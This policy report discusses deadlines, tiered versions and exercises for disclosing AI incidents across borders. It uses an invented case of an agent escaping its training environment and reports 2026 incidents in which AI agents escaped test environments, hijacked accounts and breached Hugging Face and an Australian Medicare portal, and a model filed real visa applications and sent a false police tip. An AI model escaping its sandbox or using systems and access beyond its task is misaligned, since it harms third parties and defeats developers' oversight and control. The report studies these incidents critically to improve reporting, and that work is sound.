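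> The originator may delay part of a report if sharing it would do more harm than good and no handling marking would prevent that harm. It must not delay symptoms or protective steps. It tells the recipient what kind of information it is withholding, why, and when it will decide again, which must be within 14 days.

Doubts about a recipient's security are common in AI incidents, because the recipient is often the victim. State A should not email the annex to an agency whose email the agent may have read. It can telephone or send a courier instead, so these doubts seldom justify a delay.

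### Warnings before anyone confirms harm

A disclosure deadline works only if a defined event starts it. Researchers at Arcadia Impact, led by Gomez, used regulations as they stood in April 2026 to draw up eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response. Officials would go through them in order. Under the first two, they would check whether AI was a cause, how certain that is, and whether existing rules exclude this kind of incident, for example because it is military. The third is an immediate trigger for incidents involving help with weapons, stolen model weights or loss of control. The fourth groups incidents that share a root cause so that officials can assess them together. The other four cover severity, cross-border containment, irreversible damage and near misses.

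Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten cases. Five called for escalation: AI-assisted espionage by a state, mass production of sexual deepfakes, psychological harm from chatbots, a Russian influence campaign, and a network of websites that planted disinformation in AI training data. Two called for an alert: a platform for AI agents had left its database exposed, and an agent had publicly attacked a software maintainer who rejected its code.

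They discarded the remaining three cases. Nobody had confirmed that AI played a part in an alleged ricin plot, and a military targeting case was outside the scope. In the third, OpenAI had allegedly failed to alert the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting, but its AI had not caused the attack.

Gomez and colleagues' main finding for a disclosure schedule is that triggers requiring confirmed harm, which the EU AI Act and SB 53 mostly use, miss early warnings. A developer may see a thief copy a model's weights but will not see what the thief does with them, so it may never learn of the harm. By the time someone else notices, it may be too late to prevent more harm. Gomez and colleagues would escalate before harm is confirmed if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and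 its results. The precedent is the rule that countries must report even a single case of smallpox to WHO.

This is a strong argument, but it rests more on reasoning about who can see what than on the ten cases. The researchers tested their own framework and acknowledge that other assessors might classify some incidents differently. The scoring also leaves an issue unresolved, since the deepfake and chatbot cases count as escalations because of their combined severity, even though neither reached the required level in any single category of harm.

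The ricin case points to a risk in asking about AI's role first, because doubt about the cause can end the assessment before anyone asks about the weapon. The framework allows for different levels of confidence in judging AI's role, but an official who discards an incident should still record what new fact would reopen it.

In the invented case, the incident meets the third criterion at hour 0 because the agent has left its training environment and Company D has lost control of it, whether or not an outsider has gained control. Under a rule that required bodily injury or large losses, State A might never have to send anything.

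### The case against fixed deadlines

The Frontier Model Forum complains that deadlines can force companies to report before they understand the cause. People who must write before they know the facts may also write defensively. Lawyers will prefer a short, vague report that admits nothing, and the recipient will learn little from it. A deadline can even delay a report, if people wait until the due date to send one that was ready a week earlier.

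Collecting early reports can also be dangerous. *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026), from the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu, points out that manufacturers must often report an exploited flaw before a fix exists. The EU's reporting platform will therefore hold a constantly updated list of dangerous, unrepaired flaws, which would be an exceptionally attractive target for attackers.

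The best reply to the first complaint is to ask for less in the first report. ILR, Luxembourg's regulator, accepts an early warning under NIS2 before the organisation can define the incident's impact, even if the incident may turn out not to be significant. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) advises manufacturers not to delay their first report for deep technical analysis. Article 73 also allows an incomplete first report. A premature report does harm mainly when it presents guesses as findings. Marking information as "known", "estimated" or "unknown" helps prevent this.

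Legal protection can make reports less defensive. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, notifying does not by itself increase a company's liability. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a report under the Commission's template for general-purpose models is not an admission of wrongdoing, and companies can report what they know and note what is missing. An arrangement between governments should include a similar provision, although it won't protect ministers from embarrassment at home.

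One reason to leave the mechanism out of early reports is that a collection of reports could be stolen. A list of 40 locked accounts would help an attacker much less than a list of unrepaired flaws.

Having no deadlines also causes problems. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 75 incidents with self-driving vehicles in the AI Incident Database, which depends on media reports. The average reporting delay was 170 days. That figure may include later articles about old crashes, so the first news probably came sooner. Still, a government could not plan a response around information that arrives this way.

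It is unclear how much deadlines reduce the quality of reports. The Cyber Resilience Act's deadlines have applied for less than three months, and the RAISE Act's have not begun. A reasonable compromise is to set early deadlines for simple facts, allow the cause of the incident to be reported later, and require an explanation for any delay.

### The invented incident from hour 0 to day 90

State A and its partners have agreed on this schedule:

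The first report is due within 24 hours and the second at 72 hours. The annex and the public summary are due by day 7, and updates follow at least every four weeks. The final report is due on day 90. If the investigation is still open then, the originator sends a statement of progress instead and sets a new date. New facts can bring a deadline forward but never push it back. Discovering a new victim starts a separate 24-hour clock for that victim.

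The 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines match the EU's cybersecurity rules, so many companies already collect facts at that pace. Countries also have 24 hours to notify WHO of a serious outbreak after assessing it. The four-week deadline comes from the general-purpose AI code. The 90-day deadline is much shorter than the one-year deadline in aviation because AI models change quickly and other developers may already be using a similar design.

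The table shows what each reader receives. Hour 0 is 14:00 on 3 March, and State C first appears as one of the contact points that received the short alert.

| Time | What has changed | State B | State C | Annex readers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 0, 3 March | Company D tells State A | Nothing yet | Nothing yet | Nothing yet | Nothing yet |
| Hour 3 | State A has symptoms to share | First report | Short alert with network addresses | Nothing yet | Nothing yet |
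| Hour 24, 4 March | Company D has searched its older records and found no earlier activity | Promised update | Nothing new | Nothing yet | Nothing yet |
| Hour 60, 6 March | Investigators find the link to State C | Telephone call | Telephone call | Notice to prepare | Nothing yet |
| Hour 62 | State A has collected the signs found in State C | Report due at hour 72, sent early | First full report | Nothing yet | Nothing yet |
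| Hour 70 | States B and C have read the draft summary | Final text | Final text | Nothing yet | First summary |
| Day 4, 7 March | Engineers can spare time for the annex | Nothing new | Nothing new | Parts sent as documents; briefing on the way in | Nothing new |
| Day 6, 9 March | State B's agency finds no altered data but can't rule out copying | Update | Update | Nothing new | Promised update |
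| Day 7, 10 March | The reading room is ready | Nothing new | Nothing new | Record of the agent's actions | Nothing new |
| Day 14, 17 March | Investigators confirm that the agent used a flaw in sign-in software | Protective steps | Protective steps | Evidence about the flaw | Network addresses |
| Day 19, 22 March | The software's maker issues a fix | Request to install it | Request to install it | Details of the fix | Advice to install the update |
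| Day 28, 31 March | Both countries have installed and checked the fix | Type of flaw | Type of flaw | Results of the checks | Short description of the flaw |
| Day 45, 17 April | Records and repeated tests show no sign of an outsider | Revised cause | Revised cause | Test results | Revised summary |
| Day 73, 15 May | Four weeks have passed since the last update, with no new findings | Short update | Short update | Short update | Short update |
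| Day 90, 1 June | The investigation ends with one question open | Final report | Final report | Final edition | Final summary |

At hour 60, State A still had twelve hours to write its next report to State B and until 10 March to publish a summary. The link to State C brings both deadlines forward. State A sends the report early because an agent that reached two countries may have left other traces, and State B should search for the signs found in State C. It publishes the summary four days early because more countries may now be at risk, and so many officials know about the incident that it could soon be in the news.

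State C's clock starts at hour 60, so State A has until hour 84 to send a full report. It needs only two hours, because it can reuse the form it filled in for State B. State A leaves out anything that came from State B's records until State B agrees to share it. State C's experts join the annex's readers, and the documents reach them on day 4 instead of day 7. The reading room still opens on day 7, because people have to travel to it.

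If every discovery restarted all the clocks, State B's 72-hour report would have been due at hour 132 instead of hour 72. A sender could then delay an awkward report each time the incident got worse.

Countries beyond these three may use the same sign-in software, so after the confirmation on day 14, State A sends a second short alert to every contact point, advising them to limit outside access to the software until a fix is ready. A skilled reader could work out from the alert roughly where the flaw is. State A accepts this risk because an agent has already found the flaw without help, and another agent could too.

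On day 45, State A changes its entry for the suspected cause from "unknown" to "estimated" and writes that the agent acted without outside instructions. It does not mark the cause as "known" because the tests show that the agent can behave this way on its own but can't prove that it did so on 3 March. The experts from States B and C have seen the same evidence and can advise their governments whether to accept the account.

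The final report still lists one unknown. The agency's older records do not show whether the agent copied the files it opened. State A keeps the restrictions on the working steps and on the name of Company D's model, which is still unreleased. It will review these restrictions on 1 December.

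## How incidents of 2026 were disclosed, and where disclosure broke down

Three AI incidents in 2026 show how disclosure works when nobody has agreed on contact points or deadlines. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and an Australian Medicare portal, and a model that Anthropic was testing filed visa applications on a live US government website. In each case, the first warning came from a company, not a government.

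### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, the agents that had escaped from OpenAI's test environment compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems and obtained a limited amount of private data. Most of the dates in the table come from OpenAI's announcement (OpenAI, 2026), first published on 21 July and later updated, and from its August technical report.

| Date | Who contacted whom | Content |
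|---|---|---|
| 6 July | OpenAI told JFrog, which makes software that OpenAI used | A flaw that the agents had exploited in that software |
| 16 July | Hugging Face told the public | An AI agent had compromised its systems |
| 17 July | OpenAI asked Hugging Face | Whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data |
| 20 July | OpenAI told Hugging Face | OpenAI's agents were probably responsible |
| Apparently by 21 July | OpenAI told the EU's AI Office | A report that the Office later judged insufficient |
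| 21 July | OpenAI told the public | Its models were responsible; preliminary findings |
| 27 July | Hugging Face told the public | A detailed reconstruction |
| 28 July | OpenAI told the public | Seven more points, including a few accounts its models had used on other services |
| 26 August | OpenAI told the public | The technical report |

On 17 July, OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face as a worried customer. Three days later, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files that OpenAI's own agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. The two companies had been investigating the same incident, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because its investigators knew an attacker had taken them. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its records.

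They could not have established this by exchanging summaries, because the description "an AI agent broke in" would fit many incidents. Very few would involve the same two credentials and the same server. This is a good reason to include exact symptoms in a first report, even when the sender doesn't yet know who caused them.

OpenAI told the public a day after it made the connection, but it had lost much more time before that. In late May, one of its teams had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI accepts in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some early signals should have led to an earlier response. In September, Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed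 Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reported that agents had hijacked Hugging Face users' accounts and probed the site as early as May. OpenAI's technical report had also described the use of such accounts in May, but found no evidence linking this to the July breach.

### What officials received about the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's published timelines list no notice to any government. The table's date for the EU notice is based on an unsigned news report, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. It quotes a European Commission official as telling journalists on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission of their incidents before the public knew. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, confirm that OpenAI told the AI Office, but the official's remark is the only evidence here for the timing.

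The Office had little power to ask for more in July. On 2 August it gained the authority to demand documents and access to models. The Next Web put the Office's staff at 36. Fischer and Presta (*AI Goes Off Script*, 2026) report that the Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. They think it is unclear whether the law required OpenAI to report the breach. Bastians and Herbosch argue that it did, but that the law may not cover future incidents.

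Pho reported that California officials did not think the breach met the threshold in state law. The law also requires large developers to send confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, according to Cal OES, the state's emergency office. Officials might have learned from such a summary that internal models were a concern, but they would not have learned what had happened at Hugging Face.

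California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and then served OpenAI with a subpoena, Duball reported on 2 October in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, according to Smalley (2026) in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. It also alleges that OpenAI's answers consisted of public information, blog posts and redacted copies of messages with "high-level descriptions".

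If the allegations are accurate, the public got more detail than regulators did, which is the reverse of how tiered disclosure should work. Anyone could read a 38-page technical report that timed events to the minute, while officials in Brussels and California complained that they had received too little information. A regulator investigating a company wants facts that a warning would not include, such as the number of other incidents. A foreign government would also want that number, because it might be the next victim.

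The public version also gained detail slowly. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that technology executives were demanding an explanation and that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date. The next day Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called for "radical transparency" and said he had asked OpenAI to release the details for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Hugging Face took eleven days from its first announcement to publish its own account, which Fortune (2026) put at 23 pages, while OpenAI took 36 days.

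Some of that wait was reasonable. OpenAI had to examine its models' behaviour as well as the intrusion, and the makers of the faulty software needed time to repair it. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, were also able to carry out an independent investigation, and they published their results on the same day as OpenAI's report. Their investigation was the closest thing to an annex with outside readers, though they advised the public rather than any government. There seems to have been no government report for countries outside the EU.

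### OpenAI's model in the Medicare portal

The Medicare case is the clearest example of a late warning across a border. The times below come from Information Age's summary of documents the Australian government tabled in parliament in November.

| Stage | Dates, Australian time | Length |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August, at the latest | Up to 54 days |
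| From that record to the email to Services Australia | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| From the email to the first person reading it | 10 to 11 September | Almost 36 hours |
| From then to confirmation of the flaw | 11 to 15 September | 4 days |
| From confirmation to the Prime Minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials | 15 to 19 September | 4 days |
| From then to the public announcement | 19 to 24 September | 5 days |

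OpenAI found the Medicare breach while reviewing billions of past test and training runs after the Hugging Face incident. When it published its technical report on that incident on 26 August, it had known about the Medicare breach for at least two weeks, but it did not tell Services Australia for another 15 days. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI later admitted it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation.

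OpenAI's email was fairly good. It described the symptoms and the known harm, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. But OpenAI sent it to an address where members of the public report security problems, and it arrived at 2.42 am. Staff checked that inbox in a "daily sweep" but missed the email on the first day. Australia's National Cyber Security Coordinator and AI Safety Institute didn't know about the breach until nine days after the email.

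A named contact point would have removed the wait in the inbox and probably most of the delay between Australian offices, but it would not have shortened the 83 days before OpenAI sent the email. SB 53 probably did not apply, but its 15-day deadline for reporting a critical safety incident would have passed on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI wrote.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach at the UN General Assembly in New York on 23 September, local time. Telecompaper's *Australia launches probe after OpenAI AI agent accessed govt portal* reported that Albanese said the agent had accessed public and non-public files, and that there was no evidence it had seen personal information. Albanese had also expressed "extreme concern" to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and questioned the delay, according to Open Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare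 Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data* (2026).

Prime Minister Albanese said the model had written files to an internal server, but OpenAI's public account did not mention this. *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026), an article on the little-known technology site Novaknown, treated his claim as an uncorroborated allegation, noting that OpenAI's account mentioned only health statistics and file names. But OpenAI had already told Services Australia, in its restricted email of 10 September, that the model had created a small test file. This matched Albanese's statement, but because the public account left it out, readers had a reason to doubt him.

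A smaller discrepancy concerned the date of the breach. Albanese said it happened on 18 June, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026), while Information Age places it between 4 and 5 am on 19 June, eastern Australian time. Both can be right, since it was still the evening of 18 June in UTC. The difference misled nobody about anything important, but an administrator who searched only the local-time records for 18 June would have missed the breach.

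OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and offered to help Australia work out how developers and governments should identify and disclose such incidents. The apology refers to "Australian government websites", although the Prime Minister's announcement had concentrated on one portal. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) also refers to several breaches. A summary that names one system should also state whether the agent entered any others, or that this is unknown. Albanese later said OpenAI had been constructive and open since the breach became public, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026).

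In this case, the late disclosure was the first report to the affected country. The public summary came two weeks after the email, a delay that did little harm if the agent took no personal information. During those two weeks, though, government staff in Canberra worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

### Anthropic's model and the visa forms

The third incident was much less serious. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. The department did not process any of them and said its systems had not been compromised.

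Anthropic itself reported the applications to the US government. It disclosed them publicly in October, about five months after the first ones, along with other unintended actions by its models. It is less clear when Anthropic discovered the applications, so it is hard to judge how much of that time it spent deciding what to disclose.

The dates are clearer in a related case, in which another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained of a delay of about two months, but most of it passed before Anthropic knew, so a deadline that starts when the developer becomes aware would have made almost no difference. In the Medicare case, too, OpenAI may have spent more time unaware of the breach than preparing to report it.

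A first report would therefore be more useful if it gave the date of discovery as well as the date of the event. With both dates, the recipient can tell whether the sender needs better monitoring or faster reporting. In the invented case, State A's report should add the entry "The developer discovered this activity on 3 March."

In the visa case, Anthropic told the only government affected. The public version came late. Members of the public didn't need to act on it, but other developers could have used it earlier, perhaps to check whether their own models also move from a practice form to a real one. Many countries take visa applications online. If the model had found a different country's website, the same mistake would have been a cross-border incident, and Anthropic would have needed to know whom to contact there.

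### What the White House and the October practices changed

After Anthropic's disclosure, the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. A few days later, it asked Emil Michael, who oversees research and engineering at the Department of War, to design a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. NIST, NSA and CISA published their voluntary practices the next day.

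The demand calls for faster reporting than any US state law requires. A company could hardly have called a 29-day wait "immediate". However, Hoefer's account does not define the event that triggers reporting, and Fischer and Presta found no federal law that clearly requires companies to report when their agents break out. A company that disputes whether an event counts as an incident may be able to stay silent until Michael's process settles the question.

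The practices are more precise. They count a control incident even if it affects nobody outside the developer, so a company would not need to identify an outside victim before reporting. They also cover near misses, which are events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. OpenAI's observations in late May and the alert of 27 June might well have qualified. Companies can share information about both control incidents and near misses with the three agencies.

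Developers following the practices would also preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs, and write a report on the causes before restarting a system. These records would make a technical annex easier to prepare, because the sender would already have them when another government asked.

As Hoefer describes them, neither the demand nor the practices provide for warning foreign governments. The practices do include coordination with affected parties, which would cover a foreign agency such as Services Australia, so a company following them should contact it. But the company could do so without telling that country's contact point, or other countries that the agent may have reached without anyone noticing.

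Suppose both had been in place in August. OpenAI would have told federal officials about the Medicare breach soon after recording it, perhaps a month before it actually wrote to Australia. Those officials would then have had to decide for themselves whether to tell Canberra, because nothing in either document obliged them to. Michael's office belongs to the military side of the government, while the Treasury leads the talks with China and the State Department handles most diplomacy. Someone needs the job of carrying a report from the first office to the others. One sentence in Michael's process could assign it:

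> When a report suggests that an incident may have affected another country, the receiving office sends the symptoms and protective steps to that country's contact point within 24 hours.

### The PHP flaws

Restricted information about the PHP flaws of October 2026 leaked before the fixes were ready, and Arghire reported that the first attacks also came before the fixes.

Someone may have found the flaws independently, so this does not prove that the leak led to the attacks. But it shows why a sender needs a plan for the days between a leak and a fix. Silence may protect the people who run the affected software before a leak, but afterwards attackers may have heard about the flaw while administrators are still waiting for official advice.

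A leak should therefore bring the protective steps forward, even if the mechanism stays restricted. Website owners can limit access to a page, watch their records more closely or arrange for staff to work that weekend without knowing exactly what is wrong. An arrangement could include this rule:

> If someone outside the permitted readers appears to know a restricted fact, the originator tells all recipients the same day and sends any protective steps that have become urgent, without waiting to find out who leaked it.

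Looking for the source can come later. Microsoft, for example, changed what some partners received after the SharePoint attacks without naming a leaker.

### Five failures and how to recognise them

The cases suggest five failures to watch for. Each has a sign that an official can notice without knowing the full story.

| Failure | Sign | Who is likely to notice first |
|---|---|---|
| A leak from a restricted version | An outsider uses a fact, figure or phrase that appeared only in that version | Journalists' contacts, or defenders who see early attacks |
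| Readers combine harmless pieces | An outsider correctly states a withheld fact and cites only public sources | Specialists who follow the incident |
| Versions contradict each other | Two versions answer the same question differently, or one omits a fact that the other treats as important | Anyone with access to both |
| The sender holds a detail too long | A recipient has to ask for something the sender already knows, or a promised date passes | The recipient |
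| The sender leaves out an affected foreign party | That party learns of the incident from the news, a public inbox or its own records | The party left out |

**Leaks.** ABC News obtained OpenAI's email to Services Australia, and the government later tabled almost 100 pages of messages. The tabling was lawful and the incident was already public by then, so neither release seems to have helped an attacker. A company, a victim and a government may each hold a version of a disclosure, and any of them can publish it. The sender can number its documents and give each version slightly different rounding or wording. If a journalist quotes "about 40 accounts" and only one version used that phrase, the sender knows which version leaked, though not who passed it on. The differences must be too small to look like contradictions.

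Details from separate disclosures can together reveal information that one party withheld. In the match between OpenAI and Hugging Face, a pair of credentials and a server name were enough to identify the source of the breach. An outsider with bad intentions could use the same method, though none of the cases shows one doing harm this way. OpenAI's technical report calls one affected company "Organization 1", but that label would do little to protect the company if another victim's report named the same account. Before a report is published, someone should therefore read it alongside everything the other parties have already published and try to guess the withheld details.

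This is harder than checking one document, because the pieces of information can come from different countries. In the invented case, State A's second alert advises every country to limit access to some sign-in software, while State B's statistics agency might announce that it has replaced its sign-in system. Neither statement identifies the flaw, but together they show attackers where to look and which victim had it. State A and State B should agree on when to release each statement.

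A sender can correct an earlier report without contradicting itself if it dates and explains the correction. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* traces several corrections in Hugging Face's reports. The first notice left open how the breach had affected customers and partners, which Dubach considers the right level of certainty. Later edits corrected how long the attack had lasted. On 30 July, Hugging Face also clarified that the maintainers of the test OpenAI was using had taken no part in OpenAI's use of it. For the three days before that clarification, readers might have wrongly blamed the maintainers. A first report should name an outside organisation only if the recipient needs the name to act.

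The test file in the Medicare portal was a worse problem, because OpenAI had the correct fact before either public statement. A table with one row for each important fact and one column for each version would have caught it. The sender can leave a box empty if it has decided to omit a fact. But if another government is likely to mention the fact in public, the sender should include it, in words such as "The model created a small test file and did not delete any data."

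The Medicare breach is the strongest example of delayed disclosure. Fischer and Presta describe another, in which Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test by an outside laboratory. Google told the public nearly two months later, and only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for a comment. Waiting for a newspaper to ask is a very poor way to decide when to disclose, because the newspaper then chooses the day and the party disclosing has no time to warn those affected.

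A delay is harder to judge when the sender is still investigating. It may have been reasonable for OpenAI to take 36 days over a full technical report, but not to tell Services Australia nothing for 29 days, because the agency needed only the symptoms and the name of the affected portal. To judge a delay, an official can ask what the sender knew on a particular day and which protective step depended on that information. If the recipient could have taken that step that day, if told, the sender waited too long.

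When a disclosure leaves out foreign parties, the sender is the least likely to notice, since nobody on its list will complain. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI said it was contacting the owners of other services that its agents had used. Contacting the service is enough for a reused password, but it may not be enough if the service holds data for a ministry in another country, because the service may take weeks to tell that ministry or not tell it at all.

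The sender should therefore ask each affected organisation where its users and customers are, and send at least a short alert to those countries' contact points. This question was unnecessary in the Medicare case, because OpenAI knew when it recorded the breach that the portal belonged to the Australian government.

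## Testing the arrangement before it is needed

OpenAI's warning about the Medicare portal waited almost 36 hours in an inbox that staff checked once a day. A test message could have exposed that weakness months earlier with almost no effort. Other weaknesses take more work to find. Staff at a contact point may answer within minutes but not understand the report, or may understand it and forward it to someone who should not have it.

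### Nuclear exercises at three levels

The IAEA uses Convention Exercises (ConvEx) to test the 1986 notification convention and a companion treaty on assistance. The levels in the table come from the IAEA's *EPR exercises and training*.

| Level | What it tests | Recent example | Equivalent for AI incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvEx-1 | Whether contact points answer at any hour, and how fast | Regular test messages | An unannounced test message |
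| ConvEx-2 | One part of the system, such as communication procedures or requests for help | An eight-hour exercise in informing the public, February 2025 | Writing a government report from a company's notes |
| ConvEx-3 | The whole response to a severe emergency | A simulated reactor accident in Romania, June 2025 | All three versions, with several affected countries |

The simplest test is to send a message and ask for confirmation. The IAEA reports that only 42 per cent of emergency contact points confirmed a test message in 2024, down from 51 per cent in 2023. The tests used its secure website and other channels such as email and fax. The figures do not show whether contact points had to confirm through every channel, so some that failed may still have read the message. Even so, this is a poor result for a system based on a 1986 treaty. A new AI channel is unlikely to do better without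 regular checks, and State A should telephone as well as write.

In the February 2025 exercise, people from 28 countries practised informing the public while facing misinformation on a social media simulator. The IAEA reported that they published more than 90 press statements and 300 social media posts in eight hours. At about one press statement every five minutes, nobody could check each one against the others from memory, so a shared table of facts would be essential.

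The latest full-scale nuclear emergency exercise lasted 36 hours and involved over 75 countries and 10 international organisations, according to the IAEA's *Global Nuclear Emergency Exercise Concludes, Testing International Response in Simulated Reactor Accident* (2025). It was slightly smaller than the one in 2017, which involved 82 countries and 11 organisations, according to PreventionWeb's *IAEA and Hungary to conduct international exercise to test global response*. The organisers added cyber threats to the scenario. Romania's neighbours Bulgaria and Moldova coordinated their protective measures.

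The Nuclear Energy Agency's job was to survey what governments decided in countries where the accident had not happened. An AI exercise should copy this by giving several countries the same warning and comparing their decisions. If one country disconnects its hospitals and another does nothing, the warning may have been unclear.

It is hard to tell from public information how well the 2025 exercise went. The IAEA promised a final report based on participants' feedback, but its announcement gave no response times or error counts. The IAEA's *Preparing to Assist in a Nuclear or Radiological Emergency Under all Circumstances* (2020) said the results of a smaller exercise would go on the secure website that contact points use. Keeping results private probably makes countries more willing to take part and admit mistakes, but it leaves outsiders unable to judge whether the system works. The 42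 per cent figure suggests a compromise of publishing totals without naming the countries that failed.

American experts and China both took part in the 2025 exercise, and China's own review identified areas for improvement, according to China CDC's *ConvEx-3 (2025) International Nuclear Emergency Communication Exercise Successfully Concluded*. Rivals can therefore practise together, at least when the simulated accident is in a third country, in this case Romania, and embarrasses neither of them.

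### Tests of the UN's cyber directory

The simplest check of a contact directory is a "ping" test, in which the organisers send a message and measure how long each contact takes to respond. UNIDIR's *Operationalizing Directory Points of Contact Cyber Confidence Building* (2023) found that only a few secretariats ran such tests. It recommended regularly asking countries for updated contact details.

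The UN planned the first ping of its worldwide cyber directory for 10 June 2024, according to Digital Watch's *Global POC directory established by OEWG on ICT security* (2024). Digital Watch's *UN Cyber OEWG to host simulation exercise for states* later reported that most states had taken part. That presumably means most states in the directory, because a month before the planned date, fewer than half of the UN's 193 members had nominated a contact. Neither article gives a response rate.

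Digital Watch reported that the UN had also scheduled a simulation for March 2025 to help countries practise using the directory, which had grown to 116 countries by that February. The Russian association NAIIS reported in *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) that in July 2026 Russia proposed cyber exercises under UN auspices to help developing countries build their skills.

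Without response rates, a government can't judge how far to rely on the directory in an emergency. An AI arrangement should publish how many contact points it tested, how many answered in time, and the median delay.

### Measuring each delay separately

Measurements from real disease outbreaks are better evidence about delay than a drill. But the Western Pacific median of 1.62 days covers only the posting of a report on WHO's restricted site. It excludes the time before anyone detected the outbreak and the time before the public heard about it. WHO's first public report on Covid-19 came six days after ProMED-mail's alert.

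An AI arrangement should likewise record when the activity began, when the developer discovered it, when the government learned of it, and when each reader received a version. A single figure for "reporting time" could hide whether the developer or the government was slow.

### What AI exercises have covered

The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, brought together 36 experts from 12 countries in London on 4 December 2025 as part of the Athens Roundtable. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* includes a finding titled "Response capacity exists on paper only". Many organisations have plans for AI incidents but often have not tested them, and they may not have tried out their communication channels under realistic conditions. Staff may be untrained or have forgotten their training, and rapid advances in AI can make the procedures obsolete.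 Organisations may also not know which other teams they depend on or who has the authority to decide.

This was a discussion rather than an exercise, and it measured nothing. The Future Society notes that the points raised do not represent a consensus. However, the unread email in the Medicare case supports the complaint.

The Future Society recommends that regulators organise tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imaginary emergency without touching real systems. It also wants companies to demonstrate that they can respond to an incident before they release a high-risk AI system. Companies should take part in governments' exercises too, because the quality of a government's report depends on the facts the developer supplies.

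In May 2026, the UN's computing centre ran a tabletop exercise in Geneva on an AI-driven crisis (UNICC, 2026). Technology staff from the UN and other international organisations dealt with disrupted operations, misinformation, legal problems and threats to their reputation. The exercise was about leadership inside organisations and did not test whether one government could understand and use a warning from another.

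### Five measures and suggested pass marks

The pass marks below are suggestions for an exercise with five recipient countries. No study supports these exact numbers, and with so few teams, one team's poor performance can change the result. The marks are most useful for comparing one exercise with the next.

| Measure | How to count it | Suggested pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Time to acknowledgement | Minutes until a named person replies; automatic replies do not count | At night, four of five within 30 minutes and all within two hours |
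| Recipients able to act on what they received | Teams that name a system to search, a sign to search for and a protective step within 20 minutes, without asking the sender anything | Four of five, including the country where the incident happened |
| Clarifying questions | Questions that the sender could have answered in the report with facts it already had and was free to share | No more than three per team |
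| Contradictions between versions | Facts on which two versions disagree, or an omission that makes one misleading | None about harm, protective steps or whether the activity is continuing; at most one other, corrected the same morning |
| Unauthorised onward sharing | Items that reach someone the handling marking excludes | None |

A team can score well on some of these measures despite handling the report badly. A team that asks no questions may not have read the report, so the organisers should check what it decided to do. A team that forwards nothing will get a perfect score for onward sharing, even if the people who could lock the accounts never see the list. Observers should also record whether permitted information reached everyone who needed it.

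A fast acknowledgement shows only that someone was available to answer. Response time is still worth measuring separately, and at night, because people who are waiting for an exercise to begin will answer quickly.

### A half-day exercise

The exercise uses the invented incident. States A, B and C each have a team, as do three other countries that receive only the short alert. Each team needs an official from the contact point, a technical specialist and someone who writes for the public. An engineer plays Company D, and staff from a real statistics office could play State B's agency. Unlike the teams, the organisers know the whole story.

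Company D's notes contain some traps. They include the unreleased model's name, which State A should leave out. They state that "no data was taken", although the records show only that the agent opened files. They also list times in State A's local time without the time zone.

| Clock | Time in the story | What happens | What observers record |
|---|---|---|---|
| One night in the week before | None | The organisers send every recipient an unannounced test message | Time to acknowledgement |
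| 09:00 | Hour 0 | State A receives Company D's notes and writes a report for State B and a short alert for the others | Whether State A avoids the traps |
| 09:45 | Hour 3 | Recipients write down what they would do in the next hour, without contacting State A | Ability to act |
| 10:05 | Hour 4 | Recipients may telephone State A | Clarifying questions |
| 10:30 | Hour 60 | Investigators find the link to State C, partly from State B's records; State A writes State C's first full report | Whether State A asks for State B's consent |
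| 11:00 | Hour 61 | The agency's contractor asks State B for the 40 accounts; a hospital asks for everything State B has | Onward sharing |
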